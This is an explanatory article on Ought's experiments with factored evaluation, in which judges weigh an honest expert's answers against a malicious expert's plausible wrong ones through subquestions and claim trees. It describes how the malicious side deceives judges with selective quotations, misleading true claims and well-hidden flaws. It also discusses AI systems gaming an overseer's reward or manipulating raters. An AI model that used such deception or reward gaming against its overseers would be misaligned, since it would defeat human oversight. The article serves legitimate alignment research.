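# Factored evaluation: Ought's experiments on judging answers through subquestions

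## What is factored evaluation, and why did Ought adopt it?

Factored evaluation is a method for choosing between answers that are too hard for one person to assess directly. A judge breaks the decision into subquestions. Experts propose answers to these, and other judges assess those answers in the same way, until the remaining questions are simple enough to settle directly. Ought, a research non-profit in San Francisco, began testing the method with human participants in March 2019. It wanted to learn how people might supervise artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular whether researcher Paul Christiano's training scheme, iterated amplification, could work.

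The underlying problem is older than AI. Someone needs help from experts who work for whatever score or payment they receive. If the client can see how things turn out, as a firm sees its profits, they can pay for results. Otherwise, they may still be able to follow the experts' reasoning once somebody explains it, or may already know an expert they can trust. Economists have written a great deal about such arrangements, but they mostly assume that the truth eventually comes out, if only in part or at a cost. Ought is interested in cases where the client can check neither the result nor the full reasoning and has no particular reason to trust any expert. Many important questions are like this, and Ought gives the examples of choosing a career and choosing policies to curb climate change.

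The same difficulty is sharper in machine learning, because a system can learn only from a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can compute it for a game of Go. A person can provide it for labelling images or driving a car, by demonstrating the right behaviour or rating an attempt. The paper describes designing a transit system as "beyond human scale", because no single person can do it or take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. For such tasks, developers tend to use a proxy they can measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system trained hard to get high ratings may end up manipulating the users who give them.

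Scalable oversight refers to methods people can use to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot assess without help. Factored evaluation is one such method. It is closely related to debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner.

### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, the AI system being trained helps the human who supervises it. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team made up of the human, H, and several copies of the system, X. A round of training goes as follows.

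1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion that would help to answer it. X answers the subquestion. H does this a fixed number of times and then, with the subanswers in view, writes an answer A to the original question.
2. X trains on many such pairs of Q and A, so that it learns to predict directly what the whole team would have answered.
3. H goes back to work with the improved X as assistant, and the team produces the next batch of answers.

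The 2018 version also trains a second model to predict which subquestions the human, H, would ask and how H would combine the results. This model generates most of the training data, which reduces the amount of work H has to do.

At the start X answers at random, so the team can do only what H can do alone. X learns to copy H's simple answers. H can then answer questions that split into simple ones, X learns to answer these in a single step, and so on. An idealised calculation shows the appeal. Suppose X always learns perfectly and H always asks five subquestions. After one round X matches one person. After two rounds it matches a person with five helpers, or six people, and after three it matches a person with five such groups of six, or 31 people. After n rounds it matches (5ⁿ − 1)/4 people, which is 781 after five rounds and about 2.4 million after ten. Nobody has to assemble this team.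 X only approximates the answers the team would have given, and it may do so by quite different means, since it trains on the questions and answers but not the decompositions.

In debate, the debaters answer the subquestions, and each has a position on the main question to defend. Iterated amplification instead uses independent copies of X, which have no such stake.

The evidence in 2018 was thin. Christiano and colleagues tried five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. X learned almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, where ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program stood in for the human in every case, and Christiano and colleagues point out that experiments of this kind do not show whether people can decompose interesting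 real-world tasks. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, describes the idea as being in its very early stages.

### Factored cognition, to produce answers and to judge them

Ought set out to address that gap. It uses the term factored cognition for complex thinking split into small tasks, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. Iterated amplification cannot get far without factored cognition. If large questions do not break down into pieces that people can handle separately, a team of H and several copies of X will soon stop being better than X alone, and X will have nothing further to learn.

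In Ought's 2018 design, each participant had one question and a short time to work on it, such as fifteen minutes. They could answer it, make notes, or pass subquestions to other people, who knew only what was in the subquestion. In principle, people carrying out small steps in this way can imitate any computer program, so these limits don't rule out any computation. But it is unclear whether they can find the right program by combining short tasks. Ought's example of a hard case was an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has developed habits and intuitions by solving many easier exercises, whereas the participants would have to put all of that into words.

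Everything above concerns factored generation, which uses factored cognition to produce an answer. Factored evaluation uses it to judge an answer someone else has produced. In Ought's example, a participant in a generation experiment might see a sentence and have to list every noun in it. In the evaluation version, the participant sees two proposed answers to the same task, "dog" and "cat", and has to say which is better.

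The example is trivial, but it shows how different judging an answer is from generating one. To generate the list, people might split the sentence into words, ask whether each word is a noun, and collect the results. A judge comparing "dog" with "cat" may need to know only which of the two words is in the sentence. But a comparison only finds the better of the answers offered, so someone still has to offer a good one. If the sentence has another noun besides "dog", then "dog" beats "cat" even though it is an incomplete answer.

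"Factored cognition" at first meant only generation, and older texts use it in that sense. By October 2019, Ought was using it for both generation and evaluation.

### The reasons for the switch

Ought gives four reasons for its change of direction in March 2019. They are not equally strong.

One reason Ought adopted factored evaluation is that good answers often exist already. If an expert can produce them, there is little point in having a crowd reproduce the expert's work in small steps. The same is true if they can come from a machine-learning system trained end to end, on inputs and outputs with no supervision of the steps between. This reasoning is sensible, but relying on end-to-end systems gives up part of the appeal of the 2018 programme, which was that a bad outcome would have to pass through a series of reasoning steps that people had endorsed. Without those steps, safety depends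 entirely on evaluating the system's output. The loss is perhaps smaller than it seems, because iterated amplification also ends with a system whose internal steps nobody has endorsed.

Ought also argues that evaluating a solution is in many cases easier than finding one, and cites Sudoku as an example. Sudoku is an ideal case for factored evaluation. A finished grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, each of which must contain the digits 1 to 9, so 27 people can check it by looking at one group each, provided that someone also compares the grid with the printed clues. The rules are fixed, and every mistake shows up in some small part. Open-ended questions have neither property. Checking a claim that a long report never mentions a certain risk takes about as much reading as making the claim did. A policy can look sound in every paragraph and fail because of something it leaves out.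 When people disagree about what would count as a good answer, the judge has to settle that as well.

Another difficulty is that when right answers are rare, even a judge who seldom errs can accept mostly wrong ones. For this reason, some alignment researchers deny that evaluating answers is easier than producing them for anyone who is not already a nearly perfect evaluator. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand plausible answers to a question is right, and that a judge accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of a thousand answers, the judge will accept the right one and about ten wrong ones. Factored evaluation partly addresses this problem by giving the judge help from a rival expert, who has a strong incentive to point out what is wrong with a bad answer. Recognising a flaw when shown it is easier than finding it, but experiments are needed to learn whether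 it is easy enough.

The third consideration was that factored generation needs extremely large trees of subquestions for any task of interesting complexity, as Ought found after a few experiments. To get around this, its researchers thought of having an expert who knows the material answer for a whole branch of the tree at once, and looking inside only the most difficult branches. An adversary would choose which branches to open, and would win by finding a place where the decomposition breaks down. Ought observes that these two changes already bring the setup close to factored evaluation.

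The saving can be large. With five subquestions to each question and four levels below the top, the full tree has 781 questions, while a single path from top to bottom has five. An adversary who knows where the error lies can lead the judge down that path. (Christiano has made much the same argument for debate, that an error deep in the tree might never come up in amplification, whereas a debater can steer towards it.) But this saving depends on the adversary knowing where the error is and on the judge needing to look at only one path. Ought's judges could ask several subquestions, each of which might lead to more, and by October 2019 Ought was conceding that trees grow excessively large in factored evaluation too. Tree size therefore turned out to be a weaker reason for the switch than it had seemed in theory.

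The last reason concerns training. Factored generation produces demonstrations of good behaviour, which would be enough if an AI system could copy them exactly. If it cannot, someone has to judge which imperfect copies are better, and the demonstrations do not contain that information. Factored evaluation provides these judgments, which can serve as rewards.

Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives an example of how badly plain copying can go. A person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds, and it can knock the pile over just as the person does. A robot that always fails does what the person does 5% of the time, while one that always stacks the blocks slowly never does, so on a natural measure of similarity the best copy is the robot that fails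 every time.

A standard statistical measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also ranks the robot that always fails as closer to the person. The divergence of the robot's behaviour r from the person's behaviour h is the sum of r log(r/h) over everything the robot might do. For a robot that always fails, it is log(1/0.05), or about 3. For a robot that ever stacks the blocks slowly, it is infinite, because the person never does so and h is zero. Yet anyone who rated the results would prefer the slow robot. This seems to be the best of Ought's four reasons, because it depends only on the learner being unable to copy its teacher exactly, which is bound to happen eventually when the teacher grows more capable in every round. It applies regardless of how large the trees are or whether checking is easy. Ought expected that deployed systems would probably use both evaluation and generation, or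 some combination of the two.

### Imitation or reinforcement learning?

In imitation learning, a system learns to reproduce examples, while in reinforcement learning it tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, describes the aim of reinforcement learning as finding the answer that an amplified overseer, a human with AI assistants, would approve of most. Christiano and colleagues had trained X by imitation, but they already suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward.

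Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote about Ought's change of direction in August 2019, saw factored generation as a natural fit for imitation and factored evaluation as a natural fit for reinforcement learning, so the switch makes sense if one expects reinforcement learning to work significantly better. He was unsure what other difference it made for AI alignment, and he saw a possible drawback. Factored evaluation trains a system to evaluate, so either another system has to do the task itself or the same system has to learn both. If doing the task and evaluating it break down into different subtasks, factored generation would presumably have the advantage. Mathematical proof may be such a case, since people can check a proof line by line but don't find one that way. Ought's appeal to existing expertise partly answers this concern. It assumes that capable systems will learn the task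 end to end, guided by the evaluation, which makes the quality of the evaluation even more important.

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, accepted that *Against mimicry* explained why Christiano and Ought would want to move to reinforcement learning, but he worried about flaws in the evaluator. If some peculiar answer would fool the overseer into giving it a high score, training with enough computing power will eventually find that answer and reinforce it. He noted that recursive reward modeling, which the AI company DeepMind proposed in 2018, has the same problem. In that method, people train an AI system on a reward model learned from their own judgments, and use systems trained earlier in the same way to help them judge harder tasks. It is in effect factored evaluation with the assistants already automated, and its proposers thought that reward gaming might be its greatest weakness.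 They could point to successes in Atari games and simulated movement, but Wei Dai suspected that these were due to limited computing power and would not last. He thought imitation had problems too, but that they seemed less serious and easier to solve.

Christiano defended the switch in a reply, but he was not neutral. He sat on Ought's board, and Ought lists him as a donor. He had also called factored evaluation a major component of his best guess about how to solve the alignment problem, in which AI systems might literally take the place of Ought's participants. He added that experience might lead him to reject the scheme.

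He replied that developers could try to constrain reinforcement learning, for instance by penalising a system that drifts too far from an attempted imitation of the overseer. More importantly, he thought the flaws would need fixing in any case. To be competitive, an AI system has to be able to search through many possible actions for the one that scores best, and such a search will find the flaws in whatever does the scoring. Amplification by imitation has the same problem, since it magnifies the searching that the individual humans do. His main hope was security amplification, the idea that overseers who could each be corrupted by some input might be arranged into a team that is harder to corrupt than any of its members.

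Wei Dai doubted that the two kinds of search are equally dangerous. An overseer who decides to search knows the situation and can limit the number of candidates or avoid kinds likely to cause trouble, whereas reinforcement learning searches blindly within limits its designers set in advance. He added that breaking a task into subtasks is rather like programming, so people may introduce new flaws when they do it. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, later made a related case for imitation. If imitation succeeds completely, it is equivalent to a large tree of humans who consult one another, and one can at least reason about what such a tree would do. Completely successful training on approval would produce a tree that also contains AI systems maximising the approval of the overseers around them, and nobody knows what that would look like.

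Christiano's argument shows that imitation doesn't avoid the problem, but not that reinforcement learning makes it no worse. On that narrower question, Wei Dai seems to have the stronger case. William Saunders, who joined Ought in May 2019, had some sympathy for Wei Dai's side and leaned towards imitation wherever it was feasible. He gave a practical reason for studying the alternative, which is that its experiments with human participants are easier to run, because the trees are more manageable and experts who know the whole text can take part. These experiments are also directly relevant to Wei Dai's worry, since one of the two experts in Ought's games has to find any wrong answer that the judge will accept.

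## How did the 2019 experiments work, and what went wrong?

Ought tested factored evaluation with a game in which two experts have read a text and a judge has not. The honest expert gives the best answer they can to a question about the text, and the malicious expert gives a wrong answer that sounds plausible. The judge has to choose between the answers without knowing which expert wrote which.

1. A judge receives a question and the experts' two answers.
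2. If the judge can already tell which answer is better, they choose it and the game is over.
3. Otherwise the judge asks a subquestion, and each expert answers it.
4. A new judge takes the subquestion with its two answers and plays the same game from step 1. The answer this judge chooses goes back to the first judge, who returns to step 2.

Each subquestion can lead to more subquestions, so the games form a tree with the root question at the top. The process ends only if every branch reaches a judge who makes a choice without asking anything.

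### The rules in October 2019

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the rules used that autumn. The texts were album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork, and the root question was what the reviewer thought of the album. A judge could read at most 650 characters, or roughly a hundred words, so they could never read a whole review. They could ask up to six questions before deciding. The experts could argue however they liked, but they could not invent quotations or misstate where in the text a quotation came from.

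The rule about quotations gives the judge something to rely on. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) compare a debate that gives the judge nothing to rely on to an argument over whether a coin landed heads or tails when nobody shows the coin.

The malicious expert wins if the judge at the top accepts the wrong answer. Fooling a judge lower down helps only if the false subanswer changes that final decision. The malicious expert can therefore answer most subquestions truthfully and lie only on the one that would change the outcome.

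The reading limit is artificial, since anyone could read an album review in a few minutes. It stands in for a real gap in knowledge, where experts know more than they could explain to one judge in a reasonable time. Using a text is convenient because people can read it afterwards and check who was right. It is also easier than the real case, because a judge can understand a sentence from a review without having read the rest, but may not understand a sentence from a physics textbook without knowing physics. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, said in a June 2019 talk that he wanted to widen the gap, for instance with experts who had read a whole book or who were physicists.

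In June, the honest expert was honest only because Ought asked them to be. The malicious expert earned a reward for tricking the judge, but the honest expert earned nothing for winning, and Stuhlmüller said Ought relied on people doing the right thing. An AI system in training would give whatever answers scored well. The experiments are indirectly relevant to that case because, if judges choose the honest answer however strong the malicious expert is, a system rewarded for winning does best by being honest. As Shah pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter, this has to hold for every malicious strategy, including those that human players never think of. Ought tried to compensate by giving the malicious expert advantages that the honest expert did not have.

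### An example: the aircraft carrier made of ice

In one example from Stuhlmüller's talk, the experts had read a long Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The root question was whether, according to the article, the project could have worked. One answer was that it could not, because the approach had fundamental problems. The other was that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both sound plausible to someone who has never heard of the project.

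The judge asks for the best argument for preferring one answer to the other. The reply is that *MythBusters*, a science television show, proved that people can build a boat out of pykrete. This favours the answer that the carrier could have worked.

The judge then asks how strong the argument is. A new judge receives one reply saying that it is strong and another saying that some claims refute it. This judge can't decide between them directly either, so turns to one of those claims, that the *MythBusters* team did not think a pykrete boat would work at scale. The first subquestion is whether this claim would refute the argument if it were true, and the answer is yes. The second is whether the claim is true, and here the experts offer different quotations from the article. In one, the team concludes, among other things, that pykrete is bulletproof. In the other, the team builds a small boat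 but doubts that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. A judge who has read nothing else can see that only the quotation about the carrier answers the question.

Both quotations are genuine, but the malicious expert picked a part of the text that misses the point. The results now pass back up the tree. The team did doubt that the idea would work at scale, so the argument from the small boat is weak, and the answer it supported has lost its best argument. This does not prove the other answer, so a careful judge would also want to hear the best argument for it.

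Stuhlmüller did not present these as the best questions to ask, and a different one might have exposed the wrong answer much sooner. According to that answer, military commanders were to blame, but Winston Churchill and Lord Mountbatten, then Chief of Combined Operations, both backed the project. A judge could have asked which commanders had opposed it.

### No success rate

By October, more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on the experiments, or about two and a half hours each. Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on these reading questions. It did not report a success rate or the number of finished games. Judges would be right half the time by guessing at random, so without a success rate, readers cannot tell whether the judges did better than chance.

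A single figure might have been hard to interpret anyway. Earlier in the year Ought had been changing the set-up from week to week to improve the design before collecting data. Shah saw distinct progress but thought the experiments were still too exploratory to support any big conclusions. Ought did report three problems, which concerned the judges' strategies, their careless mistakes and the size of the trees.

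### Good strategies did not emerge from play

Ought had expected that, given clear rules and feedback, participants would discover good ways of questioning the experts by trying to win. They developed some interesting tactics, but many suited only the particular rules or Pitchfork reviews, and Ought wanted strategies that would carry over to open-ended questions. Its own staff also found it hard to invent such strategies. Ought concluded that the work needed a few people who could concentrate on it, preferably with some background in probability and logic, rather than many occasional contributors.

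It described four of the strategies people had tried. In Claim Validation, by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each answer into separate claims, and the experts give evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. This should work when a wrong answer contains a false claim. In *Debate update*, a report on later experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano describe how debaters can get around such checks by making only correct claims that leave a misleading impression overall. Their remedy was to let the debaters also argue about which answer is better, given everything said in that round.

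Malicious Credences, by Liam Donovan, has the experts state how probable it is that each answer is the better one and which parts of each are likely to mislead. They also supply the evidence that should help the judge most. A malicious expert has no reason to state these probabilities truthfully unless the scoring rewards it. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true. If the judge picks whichever expert turns out to be closer to the truth, an expert who says 99.99% will beat one who honestly says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their work on debate and adopted a scoring rule under which experts do best, on average, by giving their real probabilities.

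Christiano and Saunders suggested always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to decide between the answers, and then following it. This uses the experts' knowledge of where the difficulty is. But the malicious expert will recommend a procedure that favours the wrong answer, so another judge has to choose between procedures, which may be no easier than the original choice. In Saunders's Factored Justification, and the similar Factored Explanation by Mati Roy, the experts start by writing out a complete argument for each answer, in layers and in a standard format. The judge then checks both arguments. This is the closest of the four strategies to the claim trees that Ought used in its next experiment. Ought thought that none of the strategies was sufficient on its own, but that all of them contained ideas that could lead to better ones.

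The lack of good strategies makes any failure hard to interpret. When a judge accepts a wrong answer, it may be that no set of subquestions would have exposed it, or that the judge did not think of the right ones. Only the first explanation would count against factored evaluation itself. Shah took this difficulty as a reason to train human overseers. Ought decided to have its staff devise the strategies and then test how well people carried them out, which at least separates the quality of a strategy from the skill of the person using it.

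### Careless mistakes

Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text and chose the wrong answer. Ought did not want the malicious expert to win because of an avoidable mistake, so it began to look into ensembling. This means giving the same small task to several people and combining their judgments, in this case by a vote.

Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time, and three judges vote. The majority is wrong if two or all three of them err. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. The improvement matters more in a tree, where a decision at the top can depend on many others. If five judgments all have to be right, single judges will get them all right 59% of the time and majorities of three 87% of the time.

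It is reasonable to assume that judges err independently when their attention slips, but not when they share a confusion. If 5% of questions mislead every judge, and judges err independently on the rest often enough to bring each judge's total error rate to 10%, a majority of three will still be wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding more judges can't bring that rate below 5%. Ought (2020) found a shared confusion when several judges overlooked the same missing evidence. The game also encourages such confusions, because the malicious expert is looking for a wrong answer that most people would accept.

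Voting also takes more work. If three judges each ask six subquestions of their own, every question leads to 18 others instead of six, and Ought's trees were already too large.

### Trees that never finished

In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 participants worked on one tree for over two months without choosing an answer to the root question. The tree had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments (separate pieces of work that participants took on).

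Forty-two subquestions is a small number for this kind of experiment. If every judge asks all six questions, the root has six subquestions and these have 36 of their own, so two levels are enough to reach 42, though the real tree may have been deeper and narrower. A third level adds 216 and a fourth adds 1,296. In general, a full tree with d levels below the root has (6ᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/5 questions, counting the root. The work is also slow, because a judge who needs one answer before writing the next question has to wait for a whole branch to finish.

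Ought could not tell whether a strategy led to right answers when a tree never reached an answer, so it introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. In this version, the honest and malicious experts agree to explore only one path down the tree and defer to each other's answers on all other questions. Judges may still ask six questions at each level, but only one leads to a new game.

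| Levels below the root | Games in a full tree | Games on one path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 43 | 3 |
| 3 | 259 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,555 | 5 |

Debate has the same shortcut built in. Irving and colleagues compare it to an amateur judging which of two professional Go players is better by watching a single game, and they work through an example with prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2²⁰, about a million, and how many of these are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks a half he says is wrong, Alice divides it in the same way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime and do some addition and subtraction.

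Bob has to know at every step which half is wrong. In Most Interesting Branch, the honest expert similarly has to know which subquestion to contest. If they contest the wrong one, they have to concede a false answer elsewhere, and the judge may accept the wrong answer to the root question.

Barnes and Christiano found that an honest expert may know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. In one simplified example, a mathematical test shows that a very large number has prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest expert who denies that it has any can split the denial into two claims, that it has none below some number X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an honest expert who could always tell which one could in effect factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a debate, but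 they could construct arguments with similarly well-hidden flaws for all the physics questions they were studying.

Ought's reviews are a more favourable case, because the honest expert has the whole text and can look up what a false answer gets wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a later study of human debates about reading-comprehension questions, reports no significant problem with arguments of this kind. Reviews may cause a different problem, because a critic's opinion can depend on the balance of many small remarks, in which case no single branch settles the question.

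The experts also have to agree on which branch to explore, although they want opposite outcomes, and a malicious expert would rather explore one where their answer is sound. In their debate experiments, Barnes and Christiano considered letting each side propose the next branch and picking a proposal at random. That allowed a dishonest debater to keep returning to the same question, so Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose.

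Ought planned to spend the following months on smaller experiments, starting with single-layer trees and trying to establish robust guarantees at each step before going further.

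## Could judges who saw one step each tell true claims from false ones?

Ought reported its next experiment in January 2020, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders and five colleagues. The judges no longer asked questions. Experts wrote a short argument about a film review in advance, and each judge rated a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. Ought then used a formula to combine the ratings and decide whether to accept the claim. Evans (2020) explains in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the aim was still to learn whether iterated amplification, debate and related approaches are viable, and that the experiment involved no machine learning.

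### Claim trees

Each trial began with a randomly chosen film review. (Ought calls these Roger Ebert reviews, but other critics at Ebert's website wrote some of them.) An expert read the whole review and wrote a root claim about it, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and Ought scored the judges against this rating.

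The same expert then built a claim tree, which is the root claim together with the subclaims and quotations that support it. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations. A rebuttal might show that the review did not support a claim or that the first expert had taken a passage out of context. The first expert played the malicious role when the root claim was false and the honest role when it was true, and the second expert played the other role.

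Ought made three versions of each tree:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the root claim rested on subclaims, and each subclaim had its own quotations for and against.

A depth-2 tree needed two kinds of judgment. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100%. Others saw the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim would be if every subclaim were true. The judges of the root claim did not have to check the subclaims, because other judges were doing that.

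Ought collected 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Judges made 2,722 judgments in all. Of those, 1,552 were on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees, which had about four steps each.

In the earlier game, the result depended on how well the judge asked questions. In this experiment, the argument was fixed, every tree finished, and several people rated each step. This made the experiment much easier to score, but it also meant the judges could no longer get information that the experts had left out. In debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before naming a winner.

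### How Ought scored a tree

Ought decided whether a step passed by comparing a chosen percentile of its judgments with a threshold. Suppose four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile lies a quarter of the way along the three gaps between these numbers, which is three-quarters of the way across the first gap. It is therefore 10 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5%. If the threshold is 50%, the step fails. The whole tree then fails under the weakest-link rule, which accepts a root claim only if every step in its tree passes.

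A low percentile gives doubters extra weight. Judgments of 30%, 50%, 80% and 90% average 62.5%, which would pass, but their 25th percentile is 45%, which would not. Ought wanted this caution because it put precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, ahead of recall, the share of true claims that are accepted. The judges also tended to believe what they read. On most steps their average rating was above 50%, even when the expert who wrote the claim thought it false.

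The weakest-link rule suits a contest with a malicious expert, who may hide one bad step among several good ones. But it also makes true claims harder to accept as trees grow. If each sound step passes 90% of the time, independently of the others, a true claim with four steps passes about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and one with twenty steps passes about 12% of the time. Accepting 90% of true claims with twenty steps would require each sound step to pass about 99.5% of the time. The steps of a real tree are probably not independent, since an expert who writes one clear subclaim is likely to write others, so the acceptance rate would fall less as steps are added.

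In another respect, the rule is lenient. Four steps rated at 60% all pass a 50% threshold, but if they are independent, the chance that all four are valid is only 13%. A low percentile or a high threshold can compensate, but either one also rejects more true claims.

### The results

For each depth, Ought looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

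| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy (share of all claims classified correctly) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, judges accepted ten true claims and one false one, but they missed more than half of the true claims. For comparison, rejecting every claim would give an accuracy of 0.51. The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees rather than the stated 49, so the columns do not cover exactly the same claims. The two extra trees make little difference.

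A larger problem is that Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. The depth-0 column shows how much such a search can inflate the results. The judges there had no evidence, and their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly, which is consistent with guessing. The search still found a setting with perfect precision, because that setting accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

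The setting chosen for depth 2, the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%, was also unusual. With so few judgments per step, the 1st percentile is nearly the same as the lowest judgment. An average depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments across all its steps, so the rule was roughly to accept a claim if none of the 32 fell below 23%. The rule's result also depends on how many people judged each step, which Ought did not hold constant. If each judge has a 5% chance of giving a sound step a very low rating, the step passes 81% of the time with four judges but only 54% of the time with twelve.

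Some other settings did much worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and recall was 0.50. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision was again 0.60 and recall only 0.25. Accepting every claim would have given a precision of 0.49, since about half were true. A threshold of 29% with the 1st percentile did nearly as well as the best setting, but Ought found that good settings were rare.

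Even if Ought had fixed the best setting in advance, ten right out of eleven would be a small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true precision runs from about 59% to over 99%. Still, the result is hard to explain by luck alone. Someone who picked 11 of the 49 claims at random would get ten or more true ones less than once in 500 tries. The search over settings makes a lucky result more likely than that, though it is hard to calculate how much more.

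Some further evidence suggests that the judges noticed real flaws. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the ratings for each step, nine trees with false root claims had a step below 25%, compared with only one tree with a true root claim. Rejecting only those ten trees would have let through the other 16 false claims, so the lack of a low-rated step did not guarantee that a root claim was true. These results support Ought's conclusion that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones.

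Ought did not show that depth 2 works better than depth 1. In the table, depth-2 judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false one, but they had the advantage of seeing more text. When rating a root claim, they could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of quotations and 200 of rebuttals. (Some of the extra characters were standard wording with no new information.) Both depths did better than depth 0, but that shows only that judges do better with evidence than without it. The case for factored evaluation depends on extra levels helping, because Ought hopes eventually to use it to check claims about whole collections of books. Ought suggested that depths 1 and 2 might be too close together for a difference to show.

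### Disagreement among the judges

On average, judges rated true claims higher than false ones, but judges who saw the same step gave widely different ratings. Ought had expected occasional slips that combining several judges' ratings would smooth out. A few true claims seemed obviously true to nearly everyone, but no false claim seemed as obviously false. The experts who wrote the false claims were more confident than the judges that those claims were false.

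The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed about individual steps. If most had agreed on each step, the median and the 25th percentile would have been close together, and Ought's choice between them would hardly have mattered. Ought thought the task might not have been clear enough to participants and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. That would help show whether the disagreement came from the instructions or from the difficulty of judging a passage out of context.

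### Why judges accepted false claims

Ought studied the judges' mistakes in the setting that used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It listed nine false claims that the judges had accepted, although its precision figure of 0.60 implies eight. Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine trees, and overly complex steps had contributed to the error in eight, so most trees had both problems.

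In one example, the false claim was that a film features "a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotations from the review, one describing activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and one about "slumming brats". Someone who reads only these words might well picture teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults.

Ought describes the general pattern with conditional probabilities. Given only the quotation, the false claim has a probability above 0.6, but given the full review as well, its probability is below 0.1. The second expert has 200 characters to bring the probability down. Sometimes a quotation of 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Irony and figurative language made the problem worse, because the literal reading often seemed more plausible out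 of context.

The high-school example may be a little easier than Ought suggests. Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's 2013 review of *The East*, from which the quotations come, calls one of the activists "a Stanford-trained former aid worker" and elsewhere introduces him as the team's medic. Both phrases would fit within 200 characters and would show that at least one member of the group had left school long ago. A judge might still have hesitated, because the phrases would not establish the other members' ages.

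In the other example, the objection could not be made with a quotation of any length. The false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement was being distributed around the world even though China had banned the film. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban.

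These subclaims seem to support the root claim, but they don't show that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations and the review contained no sentence about what the argument had left out. In the earlier game, a judge who suspected a gap could have asked what exactly the reviewer was glad about, but most of these judges did not suspect one.

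To address such omissions, Ought proposed treating rebuttals as claims, with their own supporting quotations and rebuttals. The second expert could then claim that the subclaims leave out why the reviewer was glad, and a judge would only have to check whether that was true.

Both examples also show that a small piece of text can be hard to judge. The person rating the root claim about the banned film had to compare four subclaims with a sentence that combined several ideas. Ought acknowledged that many steps still required judges to weigh fine points of wording. Later work has not removed this difficulty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it an open question how much easier subtasks are to judge than the whole in hard-to-supervise alignment research.

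### Why judges rejected true claims

At the same setting, judges rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. Mistakes by the expert who built the tree contributed substantially to eight of these rejections. Some experts chose weak evidence or wrote vague claims. Others made a subclaim more specific than the root claim required. Under the weakest-link rule, one such subclaim is enough to get a true claim rejected, even if its other steps are sound. Ought thought that more feedback and review while experts were writing would prevent many of these failures.

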